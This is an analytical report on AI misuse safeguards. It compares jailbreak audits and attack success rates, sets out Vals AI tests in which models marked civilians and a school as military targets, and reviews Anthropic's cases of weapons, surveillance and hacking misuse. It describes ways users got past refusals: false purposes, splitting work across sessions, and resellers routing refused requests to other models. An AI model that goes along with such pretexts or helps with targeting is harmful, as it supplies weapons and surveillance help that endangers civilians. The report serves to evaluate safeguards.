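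All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, according to ABC News. They also said that they test their systems continually and use several layers of protection. These claims are plausible, but they aren't new test results. GAO's report concludes with observations, not recommendations, so it sets no standard for checking the improvements. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, told reporters that the technology "can be dangerous" in its current state.

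How much the platforms added is less certain. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but the platforms combined it into a plan within hours, which GAO thinks would otherwise have taken weeks or months. GAO didn't run the same exercise with a search engine alone, so that estimate is an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

### How both results can be right

Suppose an attack gets past a model's safeguards on one harmful request in twenty. FAR.AI would almost certainly discard it at the first stage, where an attack has to work on half of the requests. Someone with a free afternoon could still use it to get an answer. FAR.AI would therefore be correct to record a zero for the model, even though GAO would also be correct to record a failure.

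GAO's investigators could also change their approach when a platform refused, whereas FAR.AI's static attacks were fixed in advance. The audit suggests that this matters a lot, since the prewritten prompts failed on every platform and the improvised ones worked on all of them. FAR.AI did break Gemini and Grok, where GAO's prewritten prompts failed, with hundreds of static attacks, but it rarely copied a published prompt. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known attacks, so they wrote new versions.

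The two organisations also asked for different kinds of help. Much of an attack plan is ordinary facts, such as where a building is and when it will be full. FAR.AI kept such material out of its technical requests because its harmfulness depends on what the person intends. Someone planning a shooting, for example, can ask how to get a gun without giving the reason. So a model could refuse all of FAR.AI's technical requests and still point out a vulnerable substation to someone who hid their purpose.

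This explains the grid scenario better than the bomb scenario, because explosives were one of FAR.AI's five domains. GAO hasn't disclosed whether Claude or ChatGPT got the bomb scenario, but it assigned two platforms to each scenario at random, so there is a five in six chance that at least one of these two did. If so, the difference must come from something else, most likely the investigators' persistence, the lower bar of a single plan, or the age of the models. FAR.AI tested in the weeks of June 29 and July 13, after GAO had finished. Safeguards may also differ between the developers' programming interfaces, which FAR.AI used, and the consumer products, which GAO used, starting with the free versions.

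Which test is more relevant depends on the attacker. A lone person planning one attack needs only one workable plan, and GAO's audit comes closer to measuring that risk. A group that wants a model's steady help with a long technical project would benefit more from a universal jailbreak, and FAR.AI's results suggest that in July such a group would have found Grok or Gemini much easier to jailbreak than Claude or GPT.

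### Results for newer models

At least three of the four models in FAR.AI's table are no longer their developers' latest. Anthropic now offers Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 and Google offers Gemini 4. The July figures are still good evidence of how developers differed at the time, but they don't cover these newer models. GAO's results are older still. FAR.AI plans to add major new models to the public leaderboard it launched with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

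Some newer figures come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public contests to break them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt at a jailbreak will succeed. The attempts include both single messages and longer conversations. These are its results for three models from November 2026, with a calculation of how many attempts would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success:

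| Model | Chemical weapons: success per attempt | Biological weapons: success per attempt | Attempts for an even chance (chemical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | about 50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | about 30 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | about 12 |

The last column uses the formula

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the chance of success per attempt. It assumes that attempts are independent. They aren't quite, because some requests are harder than others and attackers learn as they go. Still, the formula shows why a rate that sounds negligible may not be. Fifty attempts are an afternoon's work for a person and much less for a program, unless the developer notices and closes the account first.

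Gray Swan counts every success, while FAR.AI counts only attacks that succeed on most of a domain's requests. A model could easily have a success rate of 2.3 percent per attempt and no universal jailbreaks, so FAR.AI's zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gray Swan's 2.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol don't show that OpenAI's safeguards have got worse. Comparing developers within Gray Swan's table is more reliable. Attempts on Gemini 4 Neon succeeded about four times as often as attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra for chemical weapons, and about twice as often for biological ones. Google's model was also the weaker one in July, although the two tests can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

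An average rate also hides how much attackers differ. Gray Swan's figures for public red teaming list 4,508 participants. Nearly three quarters of them never broke a model, while the other 1,179 did so 157,308 times, or about 133 times each on average. In the contest that ended on November 27, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

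Jailbreak success rates don't measure how often a safeguard refuses harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have a perfect score. This may matter for FAR.AI's results, because a block on biology questions as broad as the one Claude Fable 5 had at launch makes it easier to resist biological jailbreaks. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on which a model has to answer harmless requests as well as refuse harmful ones to do well. The index combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold up under common attacks.

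Counting jailbreaks also gives a trick that reveals one outdated recipe the same weight as one that gets answers across a whole field. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has proposed grading jailbreaks by severity, much as security specialists grade software flaws. The grade would depend on how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). FAR.AI's tests give a good idea of how widely a jailbreak works, and the cost estimates give some idea of how easy it is to find. Capability gain is the hardest of the three to measure. FAR.AI didn't try to measure it, and GAO's bomb squad commander could judge whether a plan would work but not whether the person who had it could have written it without help.

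## Do the safeguards cover military tasks?

The safeguards mostly don't cover military tasks. In November 2026, Vals AI, a San Francisco start-up that evaluates AI models, published tests of 14 models from eight developers on battlefield tasks such as marking targets in drone images. No classifier blocked any request. About half of the models identified targets as soon as the researchers asked, according to Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*.

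Timm and colleagues attribute developers' focus on CBRNE weapons and cyberattack to growing concern about mass-casualty weapons and hacking, and add that governments increasingly expect robust safeguards. Khlaaf and colleagues objected in 2024 that the focus on CBRN had crowded out discussion of how armed forces were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets. A classifier built to detect nerve agents isn't designed to flag an artillery unit's request to identify which vehicle in a photograph is a tank.

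Testing reflects the same priorities. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that there appear to be no plans to systematically measure how leading models respond to requests for help with an act of terrorism.

### What the usage policies prohibit

A usage policy is the set of rules that customers accept when they sign up. The rules alone don't stop anyone, but they show what a developer thinks its safeguards should prevent.

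Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, bans arming drones and developing or operating software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". A separate section on surveillance forbids tracking people or their property without consent, whether live or from old data, and gives battlefield management as an example. The policy makes an exception for journalism, as long as nobody uses the results for a forbidden purpose, so a newspaper may label the tanks in an aerial photograph but an artillery unit may not. Anthropic can also agree to different terms with particular government customers.

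Some of this wording is recent. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which announced the changes in October, says they draw on misuse the company had seen over the past year, including in weapons development and surveillance. *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic widened its weapons ban to cover the software and components that make a weapon work, after finding several attempts to use Claude to build guidance or control software.

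OpenAI's much shorter rule, in its *Usage policies* (2025), bans "weapons development, procurement, or use", including both conventional weapons and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones. The clause doesn't mention targeting, so someone has to decide whether labelling vehicles for an artillery unit counts as using a weapon. It probably does if the unit is about to fire, but it's less clear if the unit is compiling a map for next month.

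OpenAI's Pentagon contract sets different limits. *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. A model that picks out targets for an officer to approve might cross none of them. Opinio Juris calls for closer scrutiny of this kind of system because armed forces have adopted language models much faster than anyone has been able to test them for the battlefield.

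Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta used to ban military applications. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes how all four gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026 and joined xAI, which makes Grok, in seeking defence partnerships. It does not list xAI among the companies that had a ban. The institute's reviewers flagged the industry-wide move towards military work as an emerging source of harm.

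### How Vals AI ran its tests

For the first test, Vals AI built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles and soldiers, as well as civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. The researchers placed almost 200 cameras in the scene to imitate the views from attack, bomber and observer drones. Antipov (2026) explains in *ИИ выбирает мирных жителей для ударов*, on the Russian site SecurityLab, that they then used an image model to add terrain detail and video interference so that the frames would look like real drone footage. The models had to mark the military targets in each frame.

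Another test used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a primary school stands beside a military complex. A US strike hit the school on February 28, 2026, and killed more than 150 civilians, mostly children. The researchers gave the models images from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark and prioritise targets. A fence had separated the school from the complex for several years by then, and the sharper images showed children in a playground.

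The researchers ran these tests with a plain request and again with a false statement of purpose that made the task sound harmless. This table gives the main published rates.

| What the model did | Model | Plain request | With a false purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked at least one target in a drone image | GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 92% |
| Marked at least one target in a drone image | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 82% |
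| Marked the school in Minab | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| Marked the school in Minab | GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |
| Marked the school in Minab | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |
| Marked the school in Minab | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |

The drone figures come from Wilkins (2026), *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers*, which also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 each selected at least one target 71 percent of the time. Antipov gives the same figures for GPT-6 Astra and explains that they count any target, so a frame in which the model marked only a tank counts the same as one in which it marked a medic. The 92 percent figure therefore doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra picks out civilians nine times in ten, as a reader of Wilkins's headline might conclude. Wilkins also describes the pictures as footage of real scenes, but most of Vals AI's drone images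 were artificial.

GPT-6 Astra selected a target in only 6 percent of drone trials, so Vals AI's description of refusals as "uncommon" in its summary doesn't fit that model well. It may still be true of all 14 models and all three tests taken together.

Models often marked people they shouldn't have, including civilians, ambulance crews and soldiers who were surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. Vals AI also tested the models on real combat footage of a drone closing in on a soldier. Claude Opus 5.5 kept marking the soldier until the last frames. GPT-6.1 Sol refused at first, but gave his position once the researchers supplied the false purpose.

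### What happened in Minab and in the battlefield survey

*AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Minab rates rest on 32 trials per condition. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 trials after a plain request and in 23 with the false purpose, a difference too small to show an effect. The rises for the three OpenAI models are much stronger evidence of one. If the trials were independent, even the smallest rise, from none to nine, would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. But by the Wilson formula, none in 32 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 11 percent, so the OpenAI models might sometimes mark the school after a plain request too.

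The older Claude Opus 4.6 marked the school in only 6 percent of trials. It may have refused more often, marked fewer buildings of any kind, or read the images better. The rate alone doesn't show whether a model is willing to choose a school or mistakes it for a barracks. The harm to the people inside would be the same in either case, and a refusal would have prevented it.

The remaining test was a battlefield survey. Models looked at a series of images from an observer drone and reported whether a person was visible. Each time a model reported a person, a simulated strike followed, and then an image of the resulting bodies and wreckage. In one version, the model also decided where the drone should fly next.

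Most models continued after seeing casualties. GPT-6 Astra sent the drone to all 30 locations and received an image of the aftermath after 20 of its reports. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, noted in its written reasoning that people were lying on the ground, then wrote, "Must not overthink safety." Claude Opus 5.5 did better than most. In one sequence it identified what its reports were leading to and refused to continue, but only after eight strikes, whose victims included children, aid workers and a surrendering soldier. In one scenario it stopped in about 90 percent of sequences, but in only about 20 percent when the false purpose took a different form.

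### How close this comes to a working weapon

Vals AI did not measure how accurately the models find targets, whether their choices comply with the law of armed conflict, or how they would perform in a real US military workflow. It also did not ask them to decide on a strike, which models typically refuse to do. It tested the commercial versions, and the versions that developers supply to armed forces may behave differently. Some of the images were artificial, and a model that recognises this might reasonably treat the task as less serious. The real satellite images and combat footage partly address this weakness, but they cover few scenes.

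Large models are also too slow, and drones carry too little computing power, for live guidance to be practical at present, but these limits are only partly reassuring. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* points out that drones like those flying in Ukraine often use a small onboard vision model for split-second judgements and connect to bigger systems in the cloud for everything else. Vals AI worries more about a slower use, in which somebody could have a commercial model label thousands of hours of battlefield footage and then train a small targeting model on the labels. A delay of several seconds per frame would hardly matter for that job, and the small model wouldn't have the commercial developer's safeguards.

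### Is compliance always a failure?

Rescue teams, like relief agencies and newspapers, have good reasons to ask what is in an aerial image. A team that flies a drone over a flooded valley to look for people on roofs needs the same kind of answer that models gave in the battlefield survey.

Armed forces also have lawful uses for AI models, and refusals can get in the way. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of test questions based on military doctrine, counts every refusal as a failure to distinguish lawful military conduct from prohibited violence. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 refused almost nothing, while DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 refused some questions about when troops may fire, apparently because of terms such as "hostile intent". All of these models are old now, but they illustrate the familiar problem that a safeguard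 that reacts to vocabulary will block an officer trying to learn the rules.

A question about doctrine is very different from a request to mark the people in a particular field, though, so a developer could consistently want its model to answer the first and decline the second. Vals AI leaves readers to judge how much the models should have refused. The objection seems strong for plain object labelling and weaker for the tasks in the study. The requests in the drone and satellite tests were openly for military targets, and few relief agencies would word a request that way. Each question in the survey was innocent on its own, but the pictures of the dead that followed were not, and a safeguard that considered the whole conversation could have taken them into account.

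The objection also doesn't excuse the wrong answers. A newspaper or an army that asks for military targets and gets a medic, a surrendering soldier or a school has received bad information. Other research suggests that the problem isn't limited to Vals AI's pictures. In the simulated conflicts of *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), every off-the-shelf model selected some civilian targets, and the choice of model predicted the legal and moral risk better than anything else the study examined. To use such a model lawfully, an army would need it to be more accurate, and more refusals wouldn't achieve that.

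### Missing safeguards and broken ones

A user needs a jailbreak only for tasks that a safeguard covers, and can simply ask for help with other tasks. Vals AI came close to measuring these two cases separately by running each test with and without a false stated purpose.

GPT-6 Astra is mostly a case of a broken safeguard. OpenAI's training evidently covered the drone task, since the model rarely marked anything after a plain request, but the refusals didn't survive a false statement about what the work was for. If r₀ is the rate for plain requests and r₁ the rate with the false purpose, then the share of the model's initial non-compliance that the pretext removed is roughly

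(r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀).

The ratio is 0.86 / 0.94, or about 91 percent, for GPT-6 Astra and 0.46 / 0.64, or about 72 percent, for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Both figures are approximate, because a model can also leave a frame unmarked when it sees nothing to mark, and some trials that worked with a plain request may have failed with the pretext.

Claude Opus 5.5 largely lacked the safeguard. It selected targets in 71 percent of the drone trials without any pretext, and the pretext made no real difference in Minab. Wilkins's description of tricking Claude is fair for Sonnet 5.5, but Opus 5.5 mostly did not have to be tricked.

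The two faults need different fixes. OpenAI has to make GPT-6 Astra keep refusing when the user lies about the purpose. Anthropic first has to train Opus 5.5 to refuse plain requests, or put a classifier in front of it, and will then face OpenAI's problem as well. Until both companies have done this, the stricter model's refusals protect very little, because, as Timm and colleagues warn, a user refused by one model can look for another. An artillery unit that GPT-6 Astra had refused could take the same image to Claude Opus 5.5.

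Both companies responded to the study through the news site TechCrunch. Anthropic agreed that the results were unacceptable, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Это доступно каждому* (2026). Its spokesman, Eduardo Maia Silva, said the examples clearly broke its rules, that it blocks users when it notices such behaviour, and that its teams had begun work on further safeguards before the study came out. OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the company looks for misuse and suspends accounts. OpenAI is also preparing changes to how its models handle drones and drone software. Account bans are a safeguard that a count of refusals and blocks would miss, though they usually come too late to withhold the targets.

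### Anthropic's weapons classifiers

Two months before the study, Anthropic announced new classifiers that detect and block requests related to developing conventional weapons. It built them after finding people misusing Claude for weapons development, and its own simulations had shown that its models could write working guidance software for drones. Anthropic said in the announcement that the classifiers "will be imperfect" because the engineering skills involved are dual use, and that it preferred to start with something and improve it.

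Code that keeps a drone's camera centred on a moving car is useful to a film crew, but it's also most of what a drone carrying an explosive needs for its final approach. A classifier that blocked all such code would block the film crew too, while one that blocked only requests that mentioned a weapon would miss anyone careful enough not to mention one.

Vals AI sent its requests in the autumn without being blocked, most likely because the classifiers cover something else. Anthropic describes them as a response to weapons development, such as writing guidance code, while Vals AI asked models to locate targets in pictures. Its study therefore didn't test whether the new classifiers work against weapons development. It does show that they left out a large part of what Anthropic's policy forbids. The policy names targeting and battlefield management, and in November users could still ask for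 targets in plain words without setting off a classifier.

Other explanations are less flattering to Anthropic. The classifiers might cover targeting in principle but work poorly on images, or the company might have set a high threshold to avoid disrupting ordinary users. Its promise of additional safeguards is consistent with all of these explanations.

A classifier that detects open requests for military targeting looks feasible, since few harmless users ask a model to mark military targets. It would have caught much of what Vals AI sent, but it would be less effective against users who lie about their purpose or don't state it.

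## What have armed groups and state agencies obtained from proprietary models?

Armed groups and state agencies have mostly used proprietary models to do work for which they would otherwise have needed programmers, analysts and clerks. Claude has helped to write guidance software for rockets, control software for explosive drones, and a program that ranks air defences as targets. No public evidence shows that any of this weapons work led to a successful strike, but users have broken into real organisations with a model's help.

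Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report on operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Many of the users Anthropic describes lied about their purpose, a behavior that Vals AI's researchers had to imitate.

### Weapons and targeting

A group in northern Yemen worked simultaneously on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a set of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. Anthropic doesn't name the group, but SecurityWeek's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) says the Iran-backed Houthi movement controls that territory.

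The members used Claude in place of software engineers. They ran several copies at once, one to write guidance code, another to do research and a third to check the first one's code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests. The members got others through by hiding what the software was for and spreading the work over many sessions, so that no single session showed the whole plan.

The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours they were asking Claude what had gone wrong. One failed launch is weak evidence about how good Claude's help was, since new rockets often fail and the fault may have been in the hardware. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever put a working weapon into service. But the group had also built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude, so the ban on its accounts probably slowed the project rather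 than ending it.

In mid-May 2026, a small team in Russia started building a swarm of explosive drones. Claude helped write and test the core software, including the parts that coordinate the drones and steer them to a target. The team designed the swarm to choose its own targets, including people, and to detonate without human approval. The team loaded code onto real circuit boards and used a point in Donetsk, in eastern Ukraine, as its demonstration target. Anthropic doesn't report that the swarm ever flew.

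The team also trained a vision model on Ukrainian combat footage to distinguish enemy equipment from friendly equipment. This is close to the use that worries Vals AI, although Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude labelled the footage.

Anthropic believes the team members were freelancers who took both civilian and military jobs, not employees of the Russian state. It couldn't verify their claim that Russia's defence ministry funded them. Eight of the nine accounts it linked to them had been used only for ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer checking those eight individually would have seen only civilian programming.

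A defence researcher in China used Claude to build software for planning attacks on an enemy's air defences. It had about 16 modules and went through 12 versions. The software estimated what radars could detect and how well jamming would work, ranked the sites to suppress first, and planned several days of missions against them. Partway through development, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, air bases and missile batteries. Anthropic found links to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences, but doesn't report that the army adopted the software.

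Ranking sites for attack is targeting, but Claude wrote the ranking program rather than ranking the sites itself. A safeguard that looks for requests to mark targets in a picture could easily miss a request for such a program. The researcher had also connected the software to a model on an internal network, so the software may well work without Claude.

An Iran-linked user got more direct help with targeting, using Claude to build a program to gather public information about US naval forces in the region and compile it into what Anthropic calls targeting handbooks. The material included names of US personnel from photo captions, the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, and a list of websites that revealed naval movements. The user also had Claude catalogue known security flaws in shipboard equipment.

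The United States was at war with Iran that year, but Prokerala's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether Iran used the material in any military operation. All the material was public, so Claude's contribution was to collect and organise it, much as the platforms in the GAO audit did with their attack plans. In CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026), experts said that AI has made such targeting easier. That seems likely for collecting the information, but it is less certain how useful the handbooks would be in a war, because warships can stop broadcasting their identifiers.

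Anthropic doesn't say what Claude refused in the drone, air-defence and naval cases, if it refused anything.

Some of the military help was with paperwork. Another user in China had Claude draft a specification for an anti-torpedo system and a proposal of more than 200 pages, apparently meant for the Chinese navy. After each draft, the user had Claude criticise the proposal as a hostile reviewer. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find middlemen for European goods that Russia couldn't buy directly, and to write enquiries that hid the real buyer. Anthropic considers this kind of misuse particularly hard to identify because each request looks mundane.

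### What Claude refused and what users got anyway

Anthropic discloses more about refusals in its cases of surveillance, hacking and propaganda. In these five cases, Claude refused part of the work and did much of the rest.

| User | What Claude refused | What the user still got |
|---|---|---|
| An Iranian developer of spyware aimed at people in Iran | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | Spyware and fake login pages, built in smaller pieces |
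| A user linked to a Chinese police academy | A weekly report on suppressing unrest | Guidance that named ten private citizens to "control" |
| Two units tied to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | Much of their surveillance software |
| A China-aligned operation to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria | Covert interrogation and fake identities on a large scale | Profiles of vulnerable people, and messages in Syrian Arabic |
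| A Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants so that security forces would act against them | Scripts and articles, with the accusations rewritten to cite anonymous sources |

Claude mostly refused requests whose wording made the harm obvious. It complied more often with requests for software, which can look like ordinary programming until someone uses the software on people. The Iranian security units, for example, got a browser extension that looked like a religious utility but collected the identities of social media users.

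Anthropic's most precise figure, nine refusals in ten, covers only "direct requests that were facially malicious". The safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into parts that each looked harmless, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for those. It also doesn't say how many requests the figure is based on. If there were exactly ten, the 95 percent Wilson confidence interval for the true refusal rate would be about 60 to 98 percent.

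The Chinese police case involved less ingenuity. Claude refused the report but produced the guidance when the user asked again in another form. It assigned each of the ten citizens a type of "control", such as intercepting a petitioner or monitoring someone's movements. In a related case, Claude wrote daily briefings on dissidents abroad for a local state security bureau, over many sessions and without any intervention. The bureau wrote a manual so that colleagues could do the same. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in these cases.

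OpenAI's experience looks similar. IT Brew (2025) reports that ChatGPT refused clearly malicious requests from Russian-speaking criminals who were trying to develop hacking tools. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT also refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister.

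A partial refusal can still limit what users get from a model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users whose requests resembled those of Chinese public security staff. They asked ChatGPT to propose a system for watching "key persons" on social media. The model gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. Little of the advice went beyond what a database manual would contain. Claude gave the Iranian units much more specific help, in the form of working code.

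### Where the safeguards held

Anthropic's biology classifiers limited what one user could obtain. In May 2026, the company discovered a researcher outside the United States who was using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work could help scientists recognise a dangerous strain early, but it could also create one. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block these requests, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, from the company's weakest class of models, over several weeks and thousands of messages. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis, and much less help than a stronger model could have given.

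The classifiers let other sensitive biology through. A reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour for research on poxviruses. The project aimed to weaken a virus by removing a gene, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen what the gene does. Two other researchers used Claude to design or modify toxins for state-backed programmes, and the classifiers hardly interfered. Anthropic built the classifiers to stop novices from making known biological weapons, not to stop experts working on something new. The company doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm.

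Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. All the hacking in its report involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. But attackers had fewer chances to use the stronger models, because Mythos was open only to selected partners and the US export order took Fable 5 offline for part of June. Anthropic could also have missed some malicious activity.

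Better evidence comes from Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer that wanted to copy the hacking abilities of US models by training its own model on their answers, which is called distillation. It tried Fable first, but the cyber safeguards spoiled its results and it eventually gave up. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. Fable's safeguards evidently hindered a determined attacker, but they didn't stop Zhipu from getting similar material elsewhere.

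### How blocked users got back in

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, so that it would spread more easily and evade the immune system. They appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

An Anthropic investigation found a platform that resold access to AI models to dozens of life scientists from civilian and military institutions in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent their requests through computers in the United States, which made the requests appear to come from there, and used a service under which Anthropic kept no record of the conversations. If Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model instead.

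Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and warned the other AI companies involved. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform further. The scientists continued to reach Claude through other companies.

The new version of the platform sent biology requests to more permissive models by default. It included an automated test that failed if Claude received a request it would normally reject. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer described the task as harmless. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit the write-up.

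Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, sees the case as a reminder that one company's safety rules have limits. The classifier itself worked, blocking every exchange Anthropic examined about the original application.

Checks on location were even easier to evade. The Russian drone team rented servers abroad to hide where it was. Iranian propaganda offices used VPNs, which disguise a connection's origin, and registered with foreign phone numbers. The Chinese users whom OpenAI banned in June 2026 also used VPNs. Hackers sometimes skip registration and steal legitimate customers' access keys, so their requests appear to come from a business that has already passed the checks.

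Some military users may have reached Claude without knowing it. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, was secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One customer, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally.

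DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, did much the same. Some of the requests it passed on came from a technician who worked with data from an agency tied to Russia's defence ministry.

Anthropic can now require suspicious accounts to verify their identity, and it bans those that fail. This should make fraudulent accounts more expensive to run. But when a company like Moonshot stands between Anthropic and the user, the check covers only the account holder, not the person who uploaded the footage.

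Banning accounts also takes time to affect large operations. Alibaba, which ran the biggest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured, used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

Banning a user also doesn't disable software they have already built. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. It covers all three national mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards, and it can produce a dossier on any phone number without a court order. The consultant lost the account, but the platform runs on the agency's own computers with its own models, so the ban didn't affect it.

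### Cyber operations

In the best-known case, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign. According to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, AI did roughly 80 to 90 percent of the work, but outside experts thought the company had exaggerated and played down the human role.

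Later evidence has undercut the doubts about whether a model could do such work. In its 2026 investigations, Anthropic found spies, criminals and lone activists working the same way, often with attack software that anyone can download. It is harder to settle how much the humans did in the 2025 campaign, because outsiders can't inspect the conversations.

By 2026, a Russian espionage group had automated much of its routine work, using AI to research victims, prepare deceptive emails, run parts of the intrusions and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected one of the group's malicious programs, AI agents rewrote the program until the product no longer detected it. People still chose the targets and refined the system when needed. Anthropic's evidence fits public reports that connect the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russian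 intelligence.

The group targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. These thefts succeeded, whereas the outcomes of the weapons cases are mostly unknown.

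Google describes less dramatic help, some of which a good search engine can also provide. Google (2025) observed state-sponsored groups from North Korea, Iran and China trying to use AI at many stages of their work, from researching targets to stealing data. It later found that in the last quarter of 2025, government-backed groups used AI especially for research and for tricking people into giving them access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* gives the example of an Iranian group that searched for official email addresses.

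OpenAI and Anthropic seem to disagree about how much this matters. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that attackers were adding AI to old methods to move faster, and weren't gaining new kinds of attack. Anthropic agrees that the methods in its 2026 cases are familiar, but argues that speed and cheap labour are serious in themselves, since one operator can now run a campaign that used to need a team.

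The two positions are compatible, and they probably differ partly because models improved a great deal in the year between the reports. Anthropic's point also applies to the weapons cases, since Claude could help a group that was short of programmers without inventing a new kind of missile.

### How far to trust the companies' reports

These reports show that certain kinds of misuse happen, but they are poor evidence of how often. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Companies also can't report misuse they haven't detected.

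Suppose that 100 groups try to develop weapons with a model. Sixty give up when the model refuses, twenty get some help before the company notices them, and twenty get help without ever being noticed. A report on notable cases would draw on the twenty that the company noticed. Its readers might wrongly conclude that safeguards usually fail at first and that the company always eventually notices the misuse.

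Anthropic's separate analysis of cyber misuse drew on 832 accounts that it found through automated safeguards and its own investigators, and banned between March 2025 and March 2026. This is a much broader sample than a few case studies, but it still leaves out everyone the company missed. Anthropic also looked for biological research in 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 separate projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search is unusual because it also covers harmless use by these institutions, and it suggests that blocking all of the institutions would mostly block civilian work.

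A single company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that users may turn to different models at different points in their work. The Chinese air-defence researcher had a second model, and so did the scientists on the reseller platform. Anthropic can count the requests Claude refused, but it usually can't tell whether another model then fulfilled them.

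The reports rarely measure uplift, and nobody knows how far the Yemeni group would have got without Claude. Anthropic rates how mature some of the weapons software was, but that doesn't show how much Claude contributed, because a team could have built a mature system with little help from it. Anthropic does say that the users in its weapons development cases already had the hardware and knew how to use it. Claude therefore seems to have supplied expertise that skilled teams lacked, and the cases don't show that it can enable beginners to develop missiles.

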